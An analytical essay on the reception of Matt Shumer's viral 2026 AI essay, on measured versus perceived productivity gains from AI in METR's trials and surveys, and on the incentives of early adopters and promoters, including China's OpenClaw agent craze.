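Matt Shumer published his viral essay of about 5,000 words under this title on X on 10 February 2026. A shortened version, Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, appeared in *Fortune* the next day. It compares the moment to February 2020, when most people were ignoring Covid, and makes several claims of very different kinds:

- Shumer could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours, and come back to a finished product that was "usually perfect".
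- The argument over whether AI progress had hit a wall was over.
- Lawyers, accountants, doctors and other office workers would soon go through what programmers had just experienced. AI companies expected this within one to five years.
- People who adopted the tools early would have a large but brief advantage at work.

The first is a report of personal experience, while the third is a forecast about most of the professional economy. Shumer presents both with the same confidence, helped by his insider tone. "We're not making predictions," he writes, only describing what has already happened to people in technology. He says that people who pay for the best tools and use them daily "know what's coming", and that anyone who still doubts the progress has not used current models, has an incentive to play it down, or is relying on old experience. This describes many doubters accurately, but it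 doesn't allow for someone who has used the latest models and still disagrees.

Shumer's essay had more than 20 million views in its first day, according to the review *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. By the following week it had more than 80 million, during a heavy sell-off of software and finance shares, according to a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The sell-off probably helped the essay spread by giving readers a reason to think that something was already happening. Shumer also asked readers to pass the essay on to someone they cared about.

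Critics also spread the essay. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* collected reactions to it, including two from the conservative Daily Wire. One Daily Wire host praised the essay, while the outlet's Washington bureau chief mocked it as a sales pitch by a man who sells AI tools, so reactions did not simply split along political lines.

The view count of Matt Shumer's AI essay changed as people repeated it. An interviewer, in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), gave the figure as 73 million and warned that X's numbers are not always reliable. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated a similar figure with more than a third of the platform's users, which assumes that nobody saw the post twice. A critic, Pavón, wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read it over 70 million times, and the podcaster Fussman,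 in *Something Big Is Happening*, described the views as 80 million downloads. The Om.co blog post *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* guessed that very few people had finished the essay. Both admirers and critics left out the caveat that the count might be unreliable, and each error made the essay seem more important.

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, and invests in other AI companies. In his essay, he encourages readers to follow him on X for advice on models. However, he tells them to pay for Claude or ChatGPT, and the *Fortune* version does not mention his own assistant, so the essay would be an odd way to advertise his main product.

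Shumer's record is a better reason for caution. In 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. Independent researchers could not reproduce its results, and Shumer apologised, saying he "got ahead of himself", as Om.co recounts. Many readers saw his warning before they knew this history. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, the writer Nahman describes reading the essay in bed with a tightening chest and learning of Shumer's past exaggerations only afterwards.

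Matt Shumer's viral essay on AI says no field is immune, but his other statements were milder. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he said that junior lawyers faced a risk soon while partners might thrive. He also said that he had originally written the essay for his parents.

Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, makes the most useful objection to Shumer's post. A coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, so developers can train it automatically on a huge number of attempts. No such test exists for a legal strategy or a treatment plan. Kahn supports this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, on which human experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time and the automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He overstates the problem by treating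 the grader as wrong in a third of cases, since it agreed with the experts only five points less often than they agreed with each other. The level of disagreement does show how hard it is to say what good professional work is.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". He objected to its use of a chart from the research organisation METR that shows how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. Shumer had not mentioned that the chart is based on a 50% success rate. Marcus also conceded that the newest systems really could work with less supervision. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost no lies, but a good deal of real data presented without its caveats.

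Some enthusiasts also attacked the essay. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) accepted its claims about capability but complained that its gloom would encourage regulation. People with a financial interest in AI evidently don't all make the same predictions about jobs. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in May the venture capital firm a16z, a major investor in AI, dismissed forecasts of mass job losses as "unhelpful marketing".

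### Which of Shumer's claims held up

He was right that progress had not hit a wall. In the full essay, he used METR's trend to predict that within a year AI would be able to work independently for days. By November 2026, METR was reporting that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. That figure was still based on a 50% success rate, which is far from "usually perfect". But task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that critics were quoting in February.

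The claim that other fields would follow software has partly come true. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. But software can check answers in mathematics, as it can in programming, so this success fits both Kahn's argument and Shumer's. METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the strongest version of Kahn's view.

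The timetable for jobs looks too fast. Shumer's original essay said the change was more likely to take "less" than one to five years, which *Fortune* replaced with the vaguer "more disruption, and soon". Yet half of the American employees in the 2026 Gallup poll did not use AI at work. Companies can be slow to use what a model can do, as the review of the essay had argued. Its example was radiologists, whose numbers grew during nearly a decade in which people expected AI to replace them. Shumer also repeated a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, and the deadline for that is still years away.

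Reflection 70B was a sound reason to distrust the essay's author, but anyone who ignored the essay because of it would have missed an accurate warning about what AI could do. Readers who believed the whole essay would have expected an upheaval in office work that has not yet arrived.

### How doubt spreads

In 2025, ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1970s video game console. deBoer cited the defeat as proof that an LLM "literally cannot reason". The result was real and very funny, which helps explain why people repeated it. But it showed only that one chatbot played chess badly, and many people who reason well also play chess badly. By the autumn of 2026, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the claim that LLMs cannot reason was plainly wrong.

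Marcus did something similar while correcting Shumer. He complained that Shumer left out the limits of one METR study, then cited another without saying that it tested tools from early 2025. In that second study, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Marcus also listed papers on reasoning errors in AI models, again without their limits. These results were worth knowing about, but readers needed the dates to judge how well they applied to models released that month.

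Sceptics also have authorities whom others cite without checking. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" that was turning to AI because it no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, according to the programmer Luu in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. Luu thinks people cite Zitron mainly so that they can say someone has looked at the numbers. This is an impression rather than a count of citations, but it resembles the cascade model, in which each new reader relies on an earlier reader's trust.

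Both sides also attribute their opponents' views to personal motives. deBoer observed, with some justification, that enthusiasts were oddly angry at people who declined to use AI. He then suggested that one of them, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, was defensive because he had LLMs do most of his writing. Mounk denied it, and deBoer added a note accepting the denial. Om.co pointed out that Shumer and his critics were all selling something, whether a book, a newsletter or a reputation. Those interests are a reason to check each of their claims, but they are a poor way to tell which claims are true.

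## How far can users trust their own impression of what AI does for them?

Users can reasonably rely on their own experience when every commentator has something to sell. That experience is good evidence that a tool can do a particular thing. The most persuasive part of Shumer's essay was his account of leaving a computer for four hours and coming back to a finished app, and readers could try something similar the same evening. Experience is much weaker evidence of how much a tool helps overall, because judging that requires a comparison with the same work done without AI, and hardly anyone does the same job both ways.

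Memory is a poor substitute for comparing work done with and without AI. A programmer will remember the afternoon when an agent finished a week's work, but probably not the many times they spent ten minutes rewording a request. Someone who dislikes AI may remember only the failures. Some of the extra work also falls on other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but that colleagues then took longer to review it and more of it needed revision. The person using the agent can therefore feel much faster even though the team gains less.

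AI's abilities are also very uneven, so a few attempts can make it seem more or less capable than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two named in the title lead Epoch's general capabilities index and AI was by then helping to prove famous theorems. A mathematician and an office manager could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI while both describing their own work accurately.

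### The 2025 trial

In a randomised trial using data from February to June 2025, METR compared how much developers thought AI sped them up with how long their tasks actually took. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks, mostly an hour or two long, from their to-do lists on major open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

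The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers would still have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

One participant later offered two possible reasons. They would look at social media while a model was working and often stay there well after it had finished, though they were more disciplined during the trial itself. They also lost time because they kept having to correct the same small breaches of coding conventions. People probably wouldn't remember either delay clearly when looking back on their day.

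These developers knew their projects very well, so the AI of the time had less to add. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, contrasts the trial with another study that found a gain of 26%, and argues that the two measured different things. In that review, gains were concentrated among inexperienced developers and in new projects. The trial was therefore weak evidence that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025, and much stronger evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed.

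### How keen users distort a trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
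| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. One said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI.

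Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, which would each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. The average saving per task is 22%. But the developer dreads doing a 20-hour task by hand, so submits only the other eight to a trial. The trial randomly assigns those eight to be done with or without AI, and finds a saving of 5%. Randomisation makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for the tasks the developer left out.

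Missing participants have the same effect. If four developers each save 5% and a fifth saves 50%, the average is 14%. If the fifth refuses to take part, the measured average is again 5%.

Bias can also arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks in the no-AI group would be unusually short, and AI would look less useful than it was. Developers who ran agents also found it hard to report their hours, because they often did something unrelated while they waited.

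This argument assumes that keen users are right about where AI helps them most, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. If they only imagine large gains, a trial that leaves them out misses little. There is some support for the assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving before they knew whether they could use AI. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, though the measured gain was still modest. Adjusting for the missing people and tasks, with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, raised the overall figure to about 20%.

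The lower pay may also explain some of the refusals, since the first trial had offered $150 an hour, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

### Saving time on less valuable work

People can accurately judge how much faster AI makes a task and still overestimate how much it helps them, because they change what they do when some tasks become quicker. METR (2026) shows how this happens in a note published in May.

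An engineer works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but does nothing for documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between the first two figures widens when AI has a larger effect, as in a second example where a pull request that took five hours now takes one.

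| Effect of AI on pull requests | Gain on the old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

Users can overstate AI's benefit by asking how long a finished piece of work would have taken by hand, even if they estimate the time correctly. For instance, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to make by hand, but that nobody would have bothered to make without AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Epoch AI had the same problem when it used language models to estimate how long software engineers would have needed without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

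The ranking in the table also depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that people act on the gains they perceive, which may differ from the real ones, and that this could even reverse the ranking.

In July, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable a researcher's work becomes if they produce eight times as much code. One standard economic model multiplies code and other work together, each raised to an exponent that reflects its importance. If the exponent for code is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the value. A researcher who sees eight times as much code could easily overestimate the benefit.

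### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work, and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the median answers were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that the figure for March 2025 was 1.3 times. METR's first trial measured a slowdown in the same period, although it studied different people and measured time, not value.

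METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have corrected their answers, or overcorrected them, because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. Their work might also differ from that of other groups, or they might have had less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to METR, but the survey can't reliably distinguish correction from overcorrection.

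The researchers also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see public work from two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that did not fit the researchers' sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though its value had probably not increased tenfold. The other two had given too little information to judge.

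These extreme cases don't prove that the median is wrong, and METR considers a gain of that size plausible. But only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This fits a sincere belief in large gains, but nobody actually had to give up any pay.

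### Newer measurements

The slowdown of 2025 does not describe current tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Experienced users also changed their minds. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the hype about coding agents exaggerated in October 2025, but by late January 2026 he was writing of a phase shift.

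The gap between users' impressions and measurements remains. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review from November 2026, found that positive results for AI coding assistants outnumbered neutral and negative ones. Positive results were most common in studies that asked people about their own productivity, and less common in those that used objective measures or statistical tests. Developers often reported working faster while remaining critical of the tool itself. In *Vibe Coding*, the highest figures, from users and vendors, are about 70 percentage points above the lowest, from independent measurement.

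Some of this gap probably reflects real progress in the tools. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. A recent user who reports a larger gain than users showed in older experiments may be right.

Keen users are reluctant to work without AI, but they may not mind which AI they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, therefore compared two Anthropic models. Researchers randomly assigned each person one of the models and gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. Fixing the task prevented people from drifting towards work that suits AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't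 show how either model compares with working unaided, and one programming task may not be typical, but it shows that the difference between two models released in the same year can be large.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also looked for the effects of AI in a company's results, using the performance of Anthropic's models as well as staff surveys and interviews. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the result makes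 it hard to dismiss the staff's sense of working faster as an illusion.

All of this evidence comes from technical work. A programmer can at least run a program and see whether it fails. A manager who asks AI for a strategy may wait a year to learn whether it was any good, so impressions in such jobs could well be less reliable.

### Enthusiasm among people who know less

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel reported seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. But when the researchers asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

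The first study compared 27 countries, using data on AI skills and jobs as a measure of knowledge. The other six gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and measured their openness to it in different ways. In one, 234 students said how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot. In another, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. Others each asked about a thousand people whether they would rather have a human or an algorithm do tasks such as inventing a recipe or recommending a romantic partner.

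People who knew less about AI rated it as less capable than others did and feared it more, but they were also more likely to agree that it "seems magical" and to say that it gave them feelings of awe. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains their openness to AI. For example, when a program predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who doesn't know how it works may feel that it has a sense of humour, while someone who does know sees a program matching patterns.

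The last study tested this idea with 1,006 people. Some considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. Others considered related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. For the first kind of task, each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale. For the second kind, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.08-point higher preference. So people who knew more about AI were not against it in general.

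The overall link is fairly weak. In the study of general attitudes, people who gave five more correct answers scored about a fifth of a point lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured people's knowledge without trying to change it, so the studies can't show that learning about AI makes anyone less keen on it. They submitted the paper in May 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, so AI may seem less magical to people now.

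Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed Tully and colleagues' study of past use and confirmed the overall link between lower knowledge of AI and greater use. The link came mainly from less common products, such as image generators and AI health apps. People one standard deviation higher in knowledge had about a third lower odds of having used one of these. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the kind of AI that most people now use, the link was small and not statistically significant in the main analysis, although it became significant with the original study's controls.

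Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, which is a reason for caution about the surveys but doesn't refute them. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test. They will also appear, on average, to have used four of the five kinds of tool, because only one of the five answers was "Never". Random clicking would most distort the figures for the less common products, each of which between 65% and 78% of people had never used. Tully and colleagues screened people with attention checks and adjusted for general knowledge, which should remove some of this problem, and careless answering can't explain the comparison between countries.

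If the finding holds, a person's enthusiasm for AI is weaker evidence of its usefulness than it seems, because the enthusiasm can come from wonder rather than from judging how well the product works.

### From ELIZA to "thinking" models

People responded to human-like programs in surprising ways long before LLMs existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a user typed and used templates to turn the user's words into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. A user who mentioned their mother might be asked to say more about their family, though the program had no knowledge of mothers or families. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it in private.

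The tendency to read understanding into a program's human-like output is now called the ELIZA effect. The secretary knew she was typing to a computer program, which suggests that knowing this is not enough to prevent the effect. But she may not have known how the program worked, so the story doesn't contradict Tully and colleagues.

ELIZA is an imperfect guide to current AI because its replies suggested abilities it did not have at all, whereas an LLM that sounds like a good programmer often does write good programs. But a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong. People often hesitate or word things clumsily when they don't know a subject well, and users who rely on the same clues with a chatbot may trust it too much.

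The vocabulary of AI may add to this. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that many AI terms combine a narrow technical meaning with a familiar human one. Researchers call the text that a model produces before its final answer a "chain of thought", and some systems have a "thinking" setting that lengthens it. A reader easily imagines a mind at work, and a company can encourage that impression but fall back on the technical definition when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". It doesn't require an intent to deceive, since a researcher can sincerely use a word in its technical sense while the public understands it in the human one.

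One example LaCroix and colleagues give is an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title stated that the technique "elicits reasoning", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". The example is fair, but it shows only that the wording was ambiguous. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how such words affect readers.

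They also treat the improvement in "reasoning" as merely alleged, which is out of date. Models that work through a problem in this way have proved major theorems, and "reasoning" is a fair word for what they do, whether or not they have an inner life. The word's familiar meaning can also lead people to underestimate the models. Someone who is sure that a machine can't think may infer that it can't solve a problem that requires thought, much as deBoer did after the chess defeat.

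Associating AI with human qualities doesn't always make it more attractive. In the last of Tully and colleagues' studies, people were on average less willing to let AI do tasks that seemed to need human qualities, by more than a point on the seven-point scale. The study varied the tasks, not the words used to describe AI, so it doesn't directly test LaCroix and colleagues' claim. But a company that describes its product as thinking or feeling may put off some customers while impressing others.

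## What do early adopters gain from adopting and promoting AI?

A company has an obvious reason to make its product sound impressive, but its early users often have reasons too. Some learn a useful skill before their rivals do. Others gain followers, clients or a job because people see them using or praising the tool, which can happen even if the tool does little for their work.

### Who counts as an early adopter

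An early adopter is a person or organisation that takes up a technology before most of its peers. The usual categories of adopters come from 1950s research on American farmers, which the sociologist Everett Rogers extended to other technologies in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters, followed by the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%). In the farm studies, innovators had larger farms and more money, and were more willing to take risks. Early adopters were younger, well educated and often community leaders.

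In Rogers's scheme, the early majority ends once half of all eventual adopters have adopted. About half of American adults were using chatbots by February 2026, so the country had roughly reached that point even if every adult eventually adopts. If a fifth never do, it was already well into the late majority.

The categories work best for a product that stays the same, such as a type of seed. Someone who signed up for ChatGPT in 2022 and still uses it only to reword emails was an early adopter of chatbots but is a late adopter of agents. Regular use is also at an earlier stage of adoption than occasional use, as the Gallup poll of American employees showed.

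Technical people seem to have been the first to use OpenClaw, the free agent program that became a craze in China in March 2026. A report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by KrASIA, described a software designer with ten years' experience who needed nearly two days to install it. About a month later, a woman who works in family education installed it in a few minutes. These are only two people, but the early users had solved problems that later users did not face.

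This doesn't quite match Tully and colleagues' surveys, in which people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. One possible explanation is that knowledge matters most while a tool is hard to use, and a sense of wonder matters more once it's easy.

### What an early start is worth

Suppose learning a new AI tool takes 10 units of time and money. If the tool proves important, someone who learned it early gains 100 units more than someone who learned it late, before subtracting the 10 units. If it doesn't, the early learner has wasted the 10 units. When the chance that the tool proves important is p, the expected gain from learning early is 100p − 10, which is positive when p is above 10%.

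A programmer who gives the tool a 15% chance of working and another who gives it 95% will therefore both adopt it, and an observer can't tell them apart, even though the first thinks it will probably fail. Adoption alone shows only that a person puts the chance above the threshold, which can be very low.

Early adoption can also have large drawbacks. If the tool soon becomes easy enough for latecomers to catch up, the early lead may be worth only 20 units. A 5% chance of losing 100 units to a malicious program also adds an expected loss of 5 units.

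| Expected cost of adopting early | Value of the lead if the tool proves important | Chance above which adopting early pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 15, including the security risk | 100 | 15% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | Never |

In the last row, even someone certain that the tool will change the world should wait, so a person who waits isn't necessarily a sceptic.

Shumer told readers that early adopters would have a large but brief advantage, and it can be very brief. One company paid more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,450) to install OpenClaw for five or six employees and connect it to the workplace app Feishu, according to KrASIA. Less than half a month later, Feishu was offering OpenClaw "digital employees" on a live stream for 9.9 yuan.

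Early users probably learn some things that stay useful when they change tools. Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, spent two days getting OpenClaw to read his contacts, then saved the solution as a set of instructions it could reuse. Those instructions may be useless with the next agent, but the habit of breaking a job into steps and writing down what went wrong is more likely to carry over. This is a guess, and Fu's experience isn't enough to establish it.

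### What praise is worth

Promoting a tool can benefit an early adopter before anyone knows whether the tool works. Suppose a post calling it revolutionary takes effort worth 1 unit and brings attention worth 5 units the same week. If the tool later fails, the author loses reputation worth 2 units. The author comes out 2 units ahead even if the tool is certain to fail, so posting is worthwhile whether or not they believe in the tool. If the loss of reputation were 20 units, posting would be worthwhile only for someone who put the chance of failure below 20%.

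Promoters often seem to face only small penalties when their claims fail. The Reflection 70B episode did not stop Shumer's essay from going viral. Readers forget such episodes or never knew about them, and a vague forecast has no date by which it can be proved wrong. Promoters may be sincere, but sincere and insincere praise earn the same attention, so readers can infer little from the praise about what its author believes.

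Google and Microsoft paid some online creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). The figure has circulated widely, but Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, which is openly hostile to AI, traces it to a CNBC report that relied on one unnamed person familiar with the deals.

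Some of this work is plainly advertising. In 2025 Brandon Edelman, who had 1.7 million followers, made videos in which he asked Microsoft's Copilot about dating and credit card debt. Fortune (2025) reported that most of them appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had only 176,000 followers. Much of Edelman's audience may therefore never have seen them.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to link to mostly pro-industry articles. The articles defended chip sales to China and attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

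Model Republic, which has links to The Midas Project, a campaign group that criticises AI companies, describes the payments as "likely". It published its data, so others can check the pattern. Radauskas (2026) reports in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that some of the posts targeted Anthropic. So money from one part of the AI industry may also pay for criticism of another.

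It's much less clear what this marketing achieves. Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands* argues that OpenAI led from 2023 to the end of 2025 because businesses largely bought the AI consumers knew best. Ramp has data on business spending, but a better product would raise both fame and sales, so the pattern can't separate the effect of marketing from that of quality.

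Marketing has not made Americans fond of AI in general. According to Pew figures in Fortune (2026), half were more concerned than excited about it, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. By then, Anthropic had tripled its communications team to about 80 people. The Pew figures don't prove that the marketing failed, because nobody knows how people would have felt without it.

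Founders and investors can gain before a product makes a profit. The Chinese model developer MiniMax reported revenue of $79 million for 2025 and a net loss of $1.8 billion. According to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026), its shares rose by 27% in less than a week during the OpenClaw craze, and at one point the company was worth more than the search giant Baidu, which had over 230 times its revenue. A rise like that rewards shareholders who promote the technology, although it doesn't show that any particular shareholder promoted it for that reason. The rise may also have been partly justified, since agents were about to bring MiniMax more business.

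**Trainers and consultants** earn most when a tool is exciting enough that people want lessons and hard enough that they need them. An entrepreneur who went to several OpenClaw events told KrASIA that three groups dominated the stage: people selling computers that would supposedly pay for themselves within six months, people selling 99-yuan "training camps", and people promoting their own AI companies or social media accounts.

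**Researchers.** The evidence is weaker for this group. A system that sounds important should attract more grants and citations, and Vicsek and her colleagues found that university researchers were enthusiastic about their own systems in the press. But people who have spent years building something usually think it matters, and would probably praise it even if no grant depended on it.

### The OpenClaw craze

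In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the program that became OpenClaw. It connects a language model of the user's choice to their email, calendar and files, and gives the model a memory and a method for splitting a goal into smaller tasks. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster".

Gordon reported that nearly 1,000 people lined up on a Friday in March 2026 outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the internet company Tencent, where its engineers installed OpenClaw on laptops for students, retirees and office workers. People also queued at Baidu's offices in Beijing. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a Beijing rooftop bar on a Saturday night with standing room only and guests who had brought their laptops.

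Some of these people wanted the program for a specific use. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker, hoped an agent could organise what he knew about his industry, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026). Others mainly feared being left behind. "Everyone is anxious," an entrepreneur who installed the program for clients told KrASIA. Influencers told their followers to join in before it was too late, and Steinberger said that some Chinese companies might fire people for not using the program.

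By the arithmetic above, a few hundred yuan and a morning in a queue were little to give up for someone who thought their job might depend on agents. Many could have queued while doubting that OpenClaw would be useful to them. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) pointed out that the crowds also showed how hard the software was to install, since people don't queue for a program they can set up by themselves.

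Some early adopters made money by installing OpenClaw for other people. Xiong's *Raising Claws* reports that freelancers charged 100 to 200 yuan for remote installation and at least 500 yuan (about $72) for a house call. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* repeats, without confirming, one person's claim to have made 260,000 yuan in days. Another installer in the same report had no technical background and had started after seeing similar offers online. A Beijing programmer's side business grew within weeks to 7,000 orders and more than 100 employees, according to *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

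The cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had a commercial reason to help people install agents. Companies charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text, and an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat. Each installation therefore created a possible customer for tokens, and often for a rented server too. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reported that demand for tokens and rented servers rose, and that the model developer Moonshot AI gained many subscribers.

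OpenClaw came at a good time for Chinese AI developers, who had spent months cutting prices to win users. It brought them customers without the usual cost of finding them, according to a Chinese article summarised in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). They also charged less than their American rivals. One founder told Caixin that two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. On 24 February, Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens used by the ten leading models on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to China Innovation Watch, though OpenRouter handles only a fraction of the world's AI use.

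Local governments competed to attract developers. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to a business with a single owner, and the city of Wuxi promised up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry, according to Gordon. At the same time, national agencies published security warnings, and several schools and state-owned enterprises banned OpenClaw. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that state-funded media also tried to calm people because the marketing was making them fear for their jobs.

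Cheng (2026) reported in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called the "AI lobster" "incredibly easy to operate". Steinberger, who had more reason than anyone to praise it, described it as a free hobby project unsuitable for people without technical skills.

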